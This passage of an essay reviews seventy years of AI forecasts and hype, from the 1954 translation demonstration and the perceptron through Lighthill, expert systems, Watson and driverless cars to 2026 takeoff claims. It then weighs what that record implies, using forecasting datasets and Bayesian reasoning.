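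The committee also printed sample translations, including one in which a system turned the cells of different tissues into "cages of different fabrics". The sentences from 1954 were more readable than the output of ten years later because the later programs had to translate ordinary articles rather than text prepared for them.

ALPAC's verdict was partly economic. The US Employment Service in Washington had about 500 translators looking for work and not one request for a full-time translator. The committee said it might have taken a different view if it had found a pressing need. Its chairman recommended spending $2.5 to $3 million a year on the study of language by computer. He wanted the work done on a fairly large scale because small experiments had proved "seriously deceptive". Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that only a few American institutions still had translation projects. The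 Air Force kept using its machine until 1970, when it replaced it with a commercial program, Systran. Machine translation is now in everyday use, but today's programs learn from huge amounts of text instead of following Dostert's hundred rules.

### The perceptron, 1958

In July 1958 the US Navy presented the perceptron, a learning machine designed by the Cornell psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. He simulated it on an ordinary computer, and after about 50 attempts the computer learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the finished machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. According to the report, a first version that could read and write would take about a year and cost $100,000. A few days later the paper ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself". Smithsonian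 magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* describes the machine behind that headline, the Mark I, as a room-size grid of 400 light sensors.

A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold. After a wrong output, the training procedure changes the weights a little. This works for telling left from right, but it fails on some very simple tasks. Suppose a perceptron receives signals from two lights and must output yes only when exactly one of them is on. When both are off, the total is zero and the output must be no, so the threshold cannot be below zero. Each light alone must push the total past the threshold. Both together push it higher still, so the perceptron wrongly outputs yes. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved a series of such limits in their book *Perceptrons* (1969), and American funding for neural networks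 mostly stopped.

Networks with several layers of units do not have this limit, and an efficient way to train them became popular in 1986. Today's language models descend from the perceptron, and they can talk, write and interpret pictures. Much of the 1958 forecast has therefore come true, though about sixty years late.

It is unclear how far Rosenblatt shared the Navy's expectations. *Perceptron* (Dobson and Mosteirin, 2025) attributes a modest 1960 answer to him, in which he says he is studying networks that resemble biological neurons "but not necessarily better". The answer came two years after the headlines, so it may reflect second thoughts.

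### Simon and Newell's ten years

In 1957 Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, gave a lecture he had written with his colleague Allen Newell. He said that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn and that create", and made four forecasts for the next ten years. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long passages from the lecture. The table shows how the forecasts turned out.

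| Forecast for 1967 | When it came true |
| --- | --- |
| A computer will be world chess champion | 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1996 at the earliest, when a program proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra; clearly by 2026 |
| Critics will accept computer music as having considerable aesthetic value | Disputed; the 1990s at the earliest |
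| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs or statements about them | Never, if taken literally |

Simon had some evidence. A program that he, Newell and J. C. Shaw had written proved 38 of 52 theorems from a famous logic textbook. Other programs played fair checkers, and one composed music in the style of Palestrina. He warned his audience that such programs were still very few. In 1958 the three men predicted that computers would need only a "moderate extrapolation" from existing programs to gain the extra problem-solving power. That extrapolation was the weak point, because chess offers so many possible continuations that a program able to beat a beginner may need something quite different to beat a master.

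Dreyfus traced how experts exaggerated the chess results without help from journalists. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon described a chess program that still contained errors but was good in the opening. The next year the mathematician Norbert Wiener told a meeting of philosophers that chess programs could match a master's textbook moves up to some point in the middle game. At the same meeting, the philosopher Michael Scriven said that machines already played a good game. In October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat Newell, Shaw and Simon's program in 35 moves.

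Theorem-proving programs had a similar history. W. Ross Ashby, a leading figure in the field, praised a geometry program for finding a proof about the angles at the base of an isosceles triangle that he said the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years had missed. Dreyfus found the same proof in the work of Pappus, who lived around the year 300. The program's author, Herbert Gelernter, wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but this did not happen.

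AI researchers disliked Dreyfus's paper. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Papert accused him of reviving "the old game of generating curious arguments" and mocked his claim that a computer-controlled arm could hardly move fast enough to play ping-pong. Dreyfus's history of the field has proved more accurate than some of his claims about what computers could not do.

### The Lighthill report and the first winter

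By the early 1970s, Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI grants and wanted an outside opinion. It asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician, who spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and comments from people in and near the field.

Lighthill divided AI into practical automation, the use of computers to model the brain, and the building of general-purpose robots, which was supposed to connect the other two. He found respectable but disappointing results in the first two and very little in the third. He wrote that "in no part of the field" had discoveries produced the major impact that researchers had promised, and he singled out the combinatorial explosion as a general cause of the disappointment.

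If a program has 30 choices at each step, it has 810,000 ways to take four steps and about 656 billion ways to take eight. A computer a thousand times as fast can search only about two steps further in the same time. A method that solves a small puzzle by trying combinations may therefore be useless on a puzzle twice as long, even on much faster hardware. This explains why so many early results failed to scale. According to Lighthill, the programs that did well avoided this explosion of combinations by storing a large amount of human knowledge about one narrow subject. His best example, Dendral, worked out the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements.

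The report supported automation and brain research, and Lighthill praised the programming languages that AI researchers had invented. But the report caused a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and funders, which lasted almost a decade. American military funding for AI also shrank in the mid-1970s, and historians usually call these years the first AI winter.

John McCarthy, a Stanford researcher and a founder of the field, objected in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with AI and cited no specific papers. That is a fair criticism of his method, but Lighthill also drew on the views of people in the field, most of whom, he reported, admitted to being disappointed.

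### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

Interest in AI came back through expert systems like Dendral. Engineers built these programs by interviewing specialists and turning their knowledge into hundreds or thousands of if-then rules. The best-known commercial expert system, XCON, chose the parts for customers' orders at Digital Equipment Corporation from 1980 and saved the company tens of millions of dollars a year. Many firms concluded they could capture other kinds of expertise the same way.

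In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build a "Fifth Generation" of computers that would reason from large stores of knowledge, converse in ordinary language, translate, and interpret pictures. The plan alarmed other governments. Britain, where AI had been out of favour since the Lighthill report, included AI research in a new national computing programme, and the American military started its own programme.

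The rules were expensive to maintain. XCON grew to more than 6,000 rules, and its engineers had to change about half of them every year as products changed. Expert systems also failed abruptly when a case fell outside their rules. In 1987 the market for specialised AI computers collapsed because ordinary workstations could run the same software more cheaply. The Japanese project ended in 1992 after spending about $400 million. It had built working parallel computers, but Japanese manufacturers had little use for them, and the ministry offered the software free to anyone. The second AI winter lasted from the late 1980s into the 1990s.

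Rule-based programs had early success with tasks like XCON's, where a finite catalogue determines which parts fit together, but most expertise has no such catalogue. These programs survived in banking, insurance and manufacturing, usually as ordinary business software no longer described as AI.

### IBM Watson in cancer care

In February 2011, IBM's program Watson beat two champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. IBM soon presented it as a future adviser to doctors, especially in cancer care. IBM rarely gave a firm date, which makes this promise harder to test than Simon's, but its advertising described the change as already under way.

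Treating cancer is harder than answering quiz questions, which have short, agreed answers that somebody has usually written down. Patients' records are long and full of abbreviations and gaps, and good doctors may disagree about the treatment. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent $62 million on a Watson project and shelved it without using the system in routine care. University auditors criticised how the centre had managed the contracts but said they were not judging the technology. In 2018 the health-news site STAT reported, citing internal IBM documents, that another Watson product had given "unsafe and incorrect" treatment advice. Its trainers had used invented patients instead of real ones.

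In 2022 IBM sold most of its health-data business to an investment firm, which continued the databases and medical-imaging software under a new name. Language models, which were not developed from Watson, now answer many medical questions far better than it did.

### Radiologists and driverless cars

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told an audience in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was completely obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Neural networks had recently become the best method of recognising objects in photographs, which suggested they might also be able to interpret X-rays.

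Hinton's ten years ran out in November 2026. Hospitals still employ and train radiologists, and in 2025 American training programmes offered a record number of places. Regulators have cleared hundreds of AI programs for medical imaging. Some match or beat specialists at one kind of finding, such as a suspicious spot on a mammogram, but a radiologist has to notice whatever is wrong. Radiologists also choose scans, talk to other doctors and take responsibility for the result. In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction. That is a reasonable defence of his forecast about software, but it doesn't justify his advice about training.

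Promises about driverless cars followed impressive drives on selected roads. Google's cofounder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would have access to such cars within five years. In 2016 Ford promised cars without steering wheels for ride services by 2021, and Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019 Musk told investors that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020.

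None of this happened on time. Ordinary driving is easy to demonstrate, but rare events, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light, are still difficult, and a car meets few of them on any one trip. Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022. Google's project, by then called Waymo, opened a driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020. By early 2026 it provided hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week in several American cities, within areas it had mapped in advance and with remote staff to help when a car got stuck. Tesla began a much smaller service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the front seat. Brin's forecast was about three years too early for part of Phoenix, and much further off for most of the world. Many cars sold today have useful features that came from the research, such as automatic emergency braking and steering assistance.

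### Claims of 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős and made progress on eleven others. He had relied on a website, run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom, that listed the problems as open. Bloom replied that "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published. Bloom called the post a dramatic misrepresentation, and Weil deleted it.

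The claim was retracted within a few days. The model had still proved to be a good tool for searching the literature, since even Bloom had not known of the papers it found. Seven months later, another OpenAI model settled an open Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture. The October claim was still false, but anyone who took its retraction as proof that language models could not do new mathematics was also wrong.

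Marcus uses the term "Klarna effect" for employers' habit of boasting about AI job cuts and then quietly rehiring. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive said the company had focused too much on cost, quality had suffered, and it was recruiting people again.

As evidence that the pattern is spreading, Marcus quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report in which some executives say AI's costs and limitations now require them to add staff. The *Journal* also reported that companies had held back on hiring because of economic uncertainty, so some of the new hiring may have little to do with AI. Klarna is also a mixed example, because later in 2025 it said its assistant was doing the work of about 850 agents, even though it had started hiring people for the harder conversations.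 Its original claim may have been roughly right about the number of conversations but wrong about their value to customers.

Marcus also lists Musk's prediction of artificial general intelligence by 2025 among recent failures. In 2025, American prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud. They alleged that he had raised more than $40 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers in the Philippines were completing them by hand.

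### Promises that were early and claims that were false

Weil's post and the alleged claims about Nate were about the present, and anyone with the facts could have shown at once that they were wrong. Most of the famous failures were predictions, and the first three in the table came true long after their predicted dates.

| Promise | Due | Position at the end of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine translation of important kinds of text (1954) | 1957 to 1959 | In everyday use, about half a century late |
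| Machine proofs of interesting theorems in number theory (1960) | 1963 | Kept, about sixty years late |
| Computers that converse and translate (Fifth Generation, 1982) | 1992 | Kept in the early 2020s, with a different technology |
| Software that reads scans better than radiologists (2016) | 2021, or 2026 at the latest | True for some narrow tasks |
| More than a million Tesla robotaxis (2019) | 2020 | Not kept |

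Calling these forecasts early can understate how wrong they were. A translation program that worked in 2010 was no use to an agency that needed to read Soviet chemistry in 1959. The forecasters were also wrong about method. Dostert expected a hundred rules to be enough for translation, and the Japanese planners relied on logic. Simon and Newell hoped to imitate the way people choose promising chess moves, but Deep Blue won largely by examining about 200 million positions a second. The forecasters were right that machines would one day do such things, but people who invested in their methods mostly lost their money.

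Some promises cover both what a tool will do and what will follow from it, and the first part can come true without the second. Software came to read certain scans well, but hospitals kept hiring radiologists. Klarna's assistant handled many conversations, but the company still needed people.

### Interest and honest error

The best-known forecasts set near dates: Gelernter gave himself three years, Dostert three to five, Simon ten and Musk one. These cases do not fit Loeb's suspicion that forecasters choose dates so far away that they expect to be dead or retired by then. People who only wanted to avoid embarrassment would have chosen later dates.

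Simon's case is the clearest evidence that researchers believed their own forecasts. In a private email (Rapaport and Simon 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*), he called his four forecasts "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again in the same position. He was 82, with a Nobel prize and nothing obvious to gain. Researchers he never met told Lighthill that they had been naively optimistic. Conversable Economist suggests that the most imaginative and expert people may understate their field's difficulties because its advances excite them so much, which fits Simon well.

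Sincere people can still report selectively. Dreyfus complains that Newell, Shaw and Simon said nothing for three years while their chess program lost its few games, and that Simon then described a new program in a way that made the forecast seem almost fulfilled. But Dreyfus also credits Newell with admitting in 1962, "with a candor rare in the field", that most of the problems in organising such programs were still unsolved.

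The people behind the 1954 demonstration had an obvious interest in its success. IBM was selling the computer, and Hutchins writes that Dostert was convinced the field needed a practical demonstration that the idea could work. Government officials were in the audience. The grants that ALPAC lists for Georgetown from 1956 onwards total about $1.7 million, most of it from the CIA. Still, the demonstration is better evidence of salesmanship than of deceit, because IBM published the number of words, the number of rules and the way the linguists had prepared the sentences. A careful reader of the press release could have seen how little the demonstration proved.

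In 2016 Tesla released a video of a car driving itself, with a caption saying that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. A senior Tesla engineer testified in 2022 that the car had followed a route mapped in advance and that the video was meant to show what the company could build, not what customers could buy. The evidence about Musk's promise of a million robotaxis is weaker. Ten days after he made it, Tesla announced a sale of shares and bonds that raised more than $2 billion. The timing fits a financial motive, but he had made similar promises when Tesla was not raising money.

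Guessing at motives without evidence can go badly wrong. Lighthill speculated that men built robots to make up for being unable to give birth, though he called the idea "highly uncertain". A more useful clue in his report is that respected scientists wrote to him in 1972 that machines might reach human-level general intelligence in the 1980s and exceed it by 2000. They may well have believed this, but Lighthill's advice would also help decide who got grants.

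## What the record of past forecasts proves

Many people conclude that because enthusiasts have oversold AI for seventy years, those who now announce a takeoff are probably wrong too. This conclusion is reasonable only if the old forecasts were as bad as people remember and their failure is evidence against a takeoff now.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 257 predictions, dating from 1950 onward, that researchers at the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI, had collected. Ninety-five of them gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint when a forecaster had given a range.

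Experts' predictions often differed by fifty years. About a third of the expert predictions (21 of 62) and 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts knew no more about the date than anyone else. They had expected this because people develop good judgement when they soon find out whether they were right, which people predicting AI decades ahead cannot do.

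They also tested the idea that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. The idea fit the data poorly, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

The finding about experts was based on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" rather than, for example, a model or an argument. Good, Kurzweil and three others therefore appeared as both experts and non-experts. Sotala (2016) confirmed the mistake in a post with the same title. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them.

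| Forecasters | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small, but their forecasts differ a good deal. People who work on general AI expect it much sooner than other AI researchers do, perhaps because people who expect it soon are more likely to choose that work. Staff at AI companies today know more than outsiders about what their models can do, but they are probably self-selected for optimism too.

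Forecasters as a whole did not become much more cautious over time. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version of the same collection, finds that predictions made before and after 2000 placed AI about equally far in the future. The exception is a group of six predictions from before 1980, which probably placed it sooner. In a 1972 survey of more than sixty computer scientists, 42 percent expected human-level AI to take more than fifty years. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* concludes that the scientists surveyed in 1972 were not substantially more optimistic than researchers in modern surveys. The comparison is rough because the 1972 survey offered no options between twenty and fifty years.

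Better data would not fix the main problem with using such a collection as evidence against AI. Until human-level AI arrives, every prediction of its arrival whose date has passed is a failure, whether AI is one year away or impossible. At the start of 1997, every forecast of a computer chess champion that had come due had failed, but Deep Blue beat Kasparov that May.

Forecasters have repeatedly placed AI about twenty years away, which is a good reason to distrust anyone who says "twenty years" today. That record is less useful against people who expect a takeoff within two or three years, or who think one has begun. Those claims may be wrong, but people can check them much sooner.

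### How the early hype grew in retelling

Muehlhauser (2016), working for the funder Open Philanthropy, looked up many of the original forecasts. He found that early optimism about AI was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people often exaggerate it.

In 1960 Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". It isn't clear that he had human-level AI in mind, although people often quote the line as a failed prediction of it. In the same passage, he expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment, solving some kinds of unfamiliar problem and serving customers face to face.

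Another famous prediction may never have been made. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a Stanford robot could explore the moon for months, though the robot could barely get down a straight corridor. Muehlhauser cannot establish what Minsky expected in 1970, but the article is a poor source for it.

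Muehlhauser thinks the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems for narrow tasks, not human-level AI. Researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984, near the height of that boom, to warn one another against raising expectations too high. Most early papers in the field gave no dates, and some prominent scientists were openly doubtful. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that imitating brain cells would probably produce nothing spectacular within a decade or two.

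Good, who proposed the intelligence explosion, made the old forecasts most relevant to a takeoff. In 1962 he guessed that intelligent machines would bring an explosive development in science around 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for an ultraintelligent machine to 1994, give or take ten years. Both forecasts clearly failed. But Vinge's range runs until 2030 and Kurzweil's date for the merger is 2045, so their forecasts haven't failed yet. The record of failed singularity forecasts is much shorter than the record of AI hype, and most of the famous hype concerned translation, chess, medicine or cars.

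### Whether technologies follow the hype cycle

Some commentators expect AI to follow the "hype cycle", a curve that the consultancy Gartner uses to describe new technologies. Expectations rise to a peak, fall into a "trough of disillusionment" and then climb slowly to a plateau, where the technology is in productive use. *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) describes the curve as the sum of a bell curve for early expectations and an S-curve for the technology's growing maturity. It adds that researchers had found little experimental support for the cycle.

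Later tests of the hype cycle reached conflicting results. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites a 2020 study by Kaivo-Oja of 151 emerging technologies, most of which followed the general shape of the curve. That study did not include generative AI. The Economist's *Free exchange* combined Gartner's placements of technologies over the years with its own calculations and found that perhaps a fifth went from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread use. Many others spread without these swings in opinion. The investor Michael Mullany did a similar study in 2016. His firm's summary, *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Gartner Hype Cycles* (Icon Ventures), says that Gartner's predictions held up "not that well".

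Part of the disagreement may come from how closely a technology has to match the curve to count as following it. Gartner also decides where each technology belongs on its charts, so a study that relies on those charts partly measures the judgement of Gartner's analysts. The Economist's lower figure is safer to use because it doesn't depend on those charts alone, but it is still a rough estimate.

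Even if every technology followed the hype cycle, that would be weak evidence against a takeoff. The cycle describes what people expect of a technology, not how fast it improves. Investors could lose faith in AI companies while the models kept getting better. A technology that completes the cycle also ends up in widespread use, so someone who places AI at the peak is predicting disappointment followed by success.

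### When doubters and forecasters expected too little

People have exaggerated the sceptic Hubert Dreyfus's mistake about chess, much as they exaggerated Simon's. They often say he declared that computers would never play good chess, and then lost to one. He did lose to the MIT program MacHack in 1967, but he maintained that in 1965 he had only described the programs of the time. According to Muehlhauser, Dreyfus invited this kind of misreading by calling things impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the methods of the 1960s. Muehlhauser still finds his criticisms of those methods largely correct.

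Marcus's March 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" argued that larger neural networks would not by themselves become trustworthy, and that engineers should combine them with programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. OpenAI released ChatGPT eight months later, and models have improved enormously since then. The title was badly wrong as a forecast of capability. The essay's argument has held up better, because models still make things up. The Riemann proof also came from a combination a little like the one Marcus recommended, in which a neural network wrote much of the proof and a rule-based program checked it.

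Forecasting tournaments are more informative than a single critic's mistake. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people for predictions about AI, climate, war and disease. Some were experts, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The table shows the probabilities they gave to results that AI systems later achieved, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

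| What happened | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

This is good evidence that careful forecasters underestimated language models. The four results count for less than four independent ones would, because one mistaken belief about how fast such models would improve could explain them all. The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology, so they weren't doubtful of all new technology. They expected machines to remove at least 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines did.

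The Institute found no significant correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers and their beliefs about the risk of human extinction or other catastrophes by 2100. Short-term accuracy therefore did not show whose long-term forecasts to trust. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a simple program that extended current trends. That result favours extending trends for ordinary questions, but such a program cannot predict a takeoff, which would break the trend.

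Forecasters have sometimes expected too much progress in AI. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) mentions an earlier analysis of 64 AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, which found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters tended to expect faster progress than occurred. Forecasters can also be too pessimistic about software while being too optimistic about robots. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares AI researchers' predictions from 2016 with what followed. The researchers expected a program that could write simple sorting algorithms to arrive in 2026, but it arrived in 2021. They also expected a robot to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, which had not happened when Asterisk compiled its table.

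More recently, in January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best models would have a 50 percent time horizon of about 24 hours on METR's software tasks, with a likely range of 15 to 40. A month later, METR estimated one model's time horizon at about 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra wrote that her forecasts already felt "much too conservative" and guessed that the figure would pass 100 hours.

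By November the best public models could reportedly complete tasks about 40 hours long, though the set of tasks had changed. On this evidence, Cotra's January median was too low, but the result was at the edge of her original range, and her revised guess looks too high. She may have overreacted to one striking measurement with a very wide margin of error.

In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews regrets dismissing people who chose to devote their careers to AI about a decade ago, among them a future cofounder of Anthropic. He writes that their bet succeeded more than he could have imagined. He is right to take this seriously, but his examples are people who succeeded. A fair count would also include those who devoted their careers to expert systems in 1985.

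### Scoring a whole scenario

A scenario is harder to score than a single prediction because it contains many claims of unequal importance. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, wrote a year-by-year story of AI up to 2026. Williams says it has held up surprisingly well, and it was right that language models would grow into widely used assistants. Its political predictions were less accurate. Kokotajlo imagined that AI-driven propaganda and censorship would split the internet into separate worlds, and nothing on that scale has happened.

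*AI 2027* has a mixed record so far. In early 2026 its authors graded their predictions for 2025 and estimated that measurable progress had run at about two-thirds of the scenario's pace. Naam found that the length of research tasks OpenAI's models complete reliably has grown more slowly than the scenario implied. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Marcus accepts the prediction of "stumbling agents" in mid-2025 but considers each later step less plausible than the one before. He also objects that *AI 2027* does not seriously analyse any alternatives.

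Long scenarios on any subject deserve suspicion because each added step makes the full sequence less likely. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the last, the whole story has about an 11 percent chance of happening. Readers who find every step convincing can easily overlook this. But a scenario can get several steps wrong and still be right about the outcome. If AI research became fully automatic in 2030 instead of 2027, *AI 2027* would be wrong about the date, but its main warning would still be correct.

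### How much a loud claim should change anyone's mind

Bayes' rule can show how strong the record of hype is as evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a takeoff is near. Suppose also that executives and researchers are certain to make loud claims about a takeoff if one is near, and 80 percent likely to make them if none is.

In 1,000 hypothetical worlds that fit this description, a takeoff is near in 50, and people make loud claims in all 50. People also make loud claims in 760 of the 950 worlds where no takeoff is near. A takeoff is therefore near in 50 of the 810 worlds with loud claims, or 6.2 percent, so hearing the claims should raise the person's belief from 5 percent to about 6.

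The history of overselling justifies a false-alarm rate as high as 80 percent. If people rarely made such claims without good cause, so that the rate was only 10 percent, hearing them would raise the same person's belief to 34 percent. The record therefore removes nearly all the weight that a confident announcement would otherwise have. But the sceptic's inference requires the record to push belief below the 5 percent where it started, which it doesn't do.

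Loud claims would be evidence against a takeoff only if people made them less often when one was near. This could happen if a laboratory with a working loop kept quiet to protect its methods. If the chance of loud claims before a takeoff were 70 percent instead of 100, the estimated probability of a takeoff would fall from 5 percent to 4.4. Under either assumption, the claims barely change the estimate.

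Enthusiasts can also misuse the rule by treating related claims as independent evidence. Executives read the same news, talk to the same people and have similar interests, so ten of their statements are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. In the main example, a loud claim is 1.25 times as likely when a takeoff is near. Someone who treated ten such claims as independent would multiply the odds by 1.25 ten times and reach a belief of 33 percent.

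The table shows how evidence of different strengths would change three starting beliefs. Strength is the probability of seeing the evidence if a takeoff is near, divided by the probability of seeing it if a takeoff is not near.

| Starting belief | 1.25 times as likely | 3 times as likely | 10 times as likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.2% | 2.9% | 9.2% |
| 5% | 6.2% | 13.6% | 34.5% |
| 20% | 23.8% | 42.9% | 71.4% |

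Evidence belongs in the last column only if it would be rare without a takeoff. Doubling times that kept shrinking for several years might qualify, especially if compute was not growing faster. A new benchmark record would not, because steady progress also produces records. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has doubled, largely because of AI, is stronger evidence than a record but is still compatible with a one-off gain. Someone who puts the chance of a near takeoff at 5 percent, and thinks this finding is three times as likely if a takeoff is near than if it is not, should raise that estimate to about 14 percent. Nobody can measure that factor of three, and people who disagree about it will draw different conclusions from the same report.

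### What to compare AI with

The calculation still needs a starting belief. One way to choose it is to take what forecasters call the outside view, which means finding a group of similar cases (a reference class) and checking how often the event happened in them.

The estimate from Laplace's rule, the method in the coin-flip example, depends heavily on when the count begins. Seventy years of AI research have passed without a takeoff. If each year counts as a flip, the rule gives a chance of 1 in 72 for the next year and about 12 percent for the next ten years. If the count begins with the invention of farming 10,000 years ago, the chance for the next ten years drops to 0.1 percent.

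Skeptics who cite past hype compare present claims with earlier promises about AI. Those promises include honest forecasts, sales talk and alleged fraud, and they concern very different things. They give good reason to be wary of near dates and easy demonstrations. But forecasts since about 2020 of what language models would be able to do have tended to underestimate progress. Planned Obsolescence notes that the progress of 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts, as did the later Olympiad result.

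Economists more often compare AI with general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computers. None of these caused runaway growth, so the comparison suggests a very low chance of a takeoff. It is a better guide to how AI will spread than to whether AI will speed up its own development.

Robin Hanson uses a third class, the large accelerations in the growth of the world economy. He estimates that output doubled about every 250,000 years among foragers, every thousand years or so among farmers, and every fifteen years in the industrial era. If such transitions recur, another might be due, and growth after it could be far faster than anything in living memory. But this class contains only two transitions, to farming and to industry. Armstrong and Sotala tested Hanson's model by asking whether it would still hold if history had gone slightly differently. If the industrial revolution depended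 on a lucky accident, for instance, its date doesn't help predict the next transition. They concluded that the model contradicts many plausible ideas about how societies develop.

None of these classes is clearly the right one. A runaway depends most on whether the technology can do the research that improves it, and no earlier invention could do much of that. A forecaster might reasonably start anywhere between 1 and 20 percent, and the table shows how far apart the resulting estimates remain even after strong evidence. That is a good reason to put more effort into measuring the research loop than into finding better historical comparisons.

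### Scepticism about speed and scale

Williams asks what a sceptic can still reasonably believe after the results of 2026. He divides the enthusiasts' view into three claims. The first is that AI will automate most AI research within a few years and speed it up dramatically. The second is that this will quickly produce systems far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. The third is that those systems will then transform the world much faster than electricity or the internet did. Each claim predicts the direction, speed and scale of a change, and Williams doubts the speed and scale.

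Like Thorstad, he holds that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and the largest and fastest transformation in history would be extraordinary. This is an argument for a low starting belief, so it depends on the choice of reference class. It is a strong argument against expecting superintelligence next year because of a few good benchmark scores, but it is weaker once several measurements have moved in the predicted direction, since evidence should change a starting belief.

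Williams also argues that the enthusiasts are not charlatans, because well-informed people with good forecasting records share their view and the industry's products verifiably work. Several of the old promises came true decades late, which fits his distinction between direction and speed fairly well. The record gives more reason to doubt forecasts of timing than forecasts of what machines will eventually do.

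However, predicting the right direction is only a modest achievement. The prediction that AI will do more research can hardly fail, and it would have been safe in 1960. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found it hard to learn much from past long-range forecasts, partly because so many were too vague to score. If enthusiasts count every advance as a success for their view, whatever its date or size, their record will look better than it is. Sceptics can likewise avoid being proved wrong by saying only that change will be "slower than people think". Both sides would be easier to judge if they named a quantity, a date and a probability, as Cotra did.

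Williams knows of no decisive argument for his own scepticism, and he concludes that responsible sceptics must allow for the possibility that the enthusiasts are right. He thinks this possibility should weigh heavily on collective decisions. He is right even for someone who puts the probability at 6 percent, since people routinely insure their homes against fires that are far less likely.
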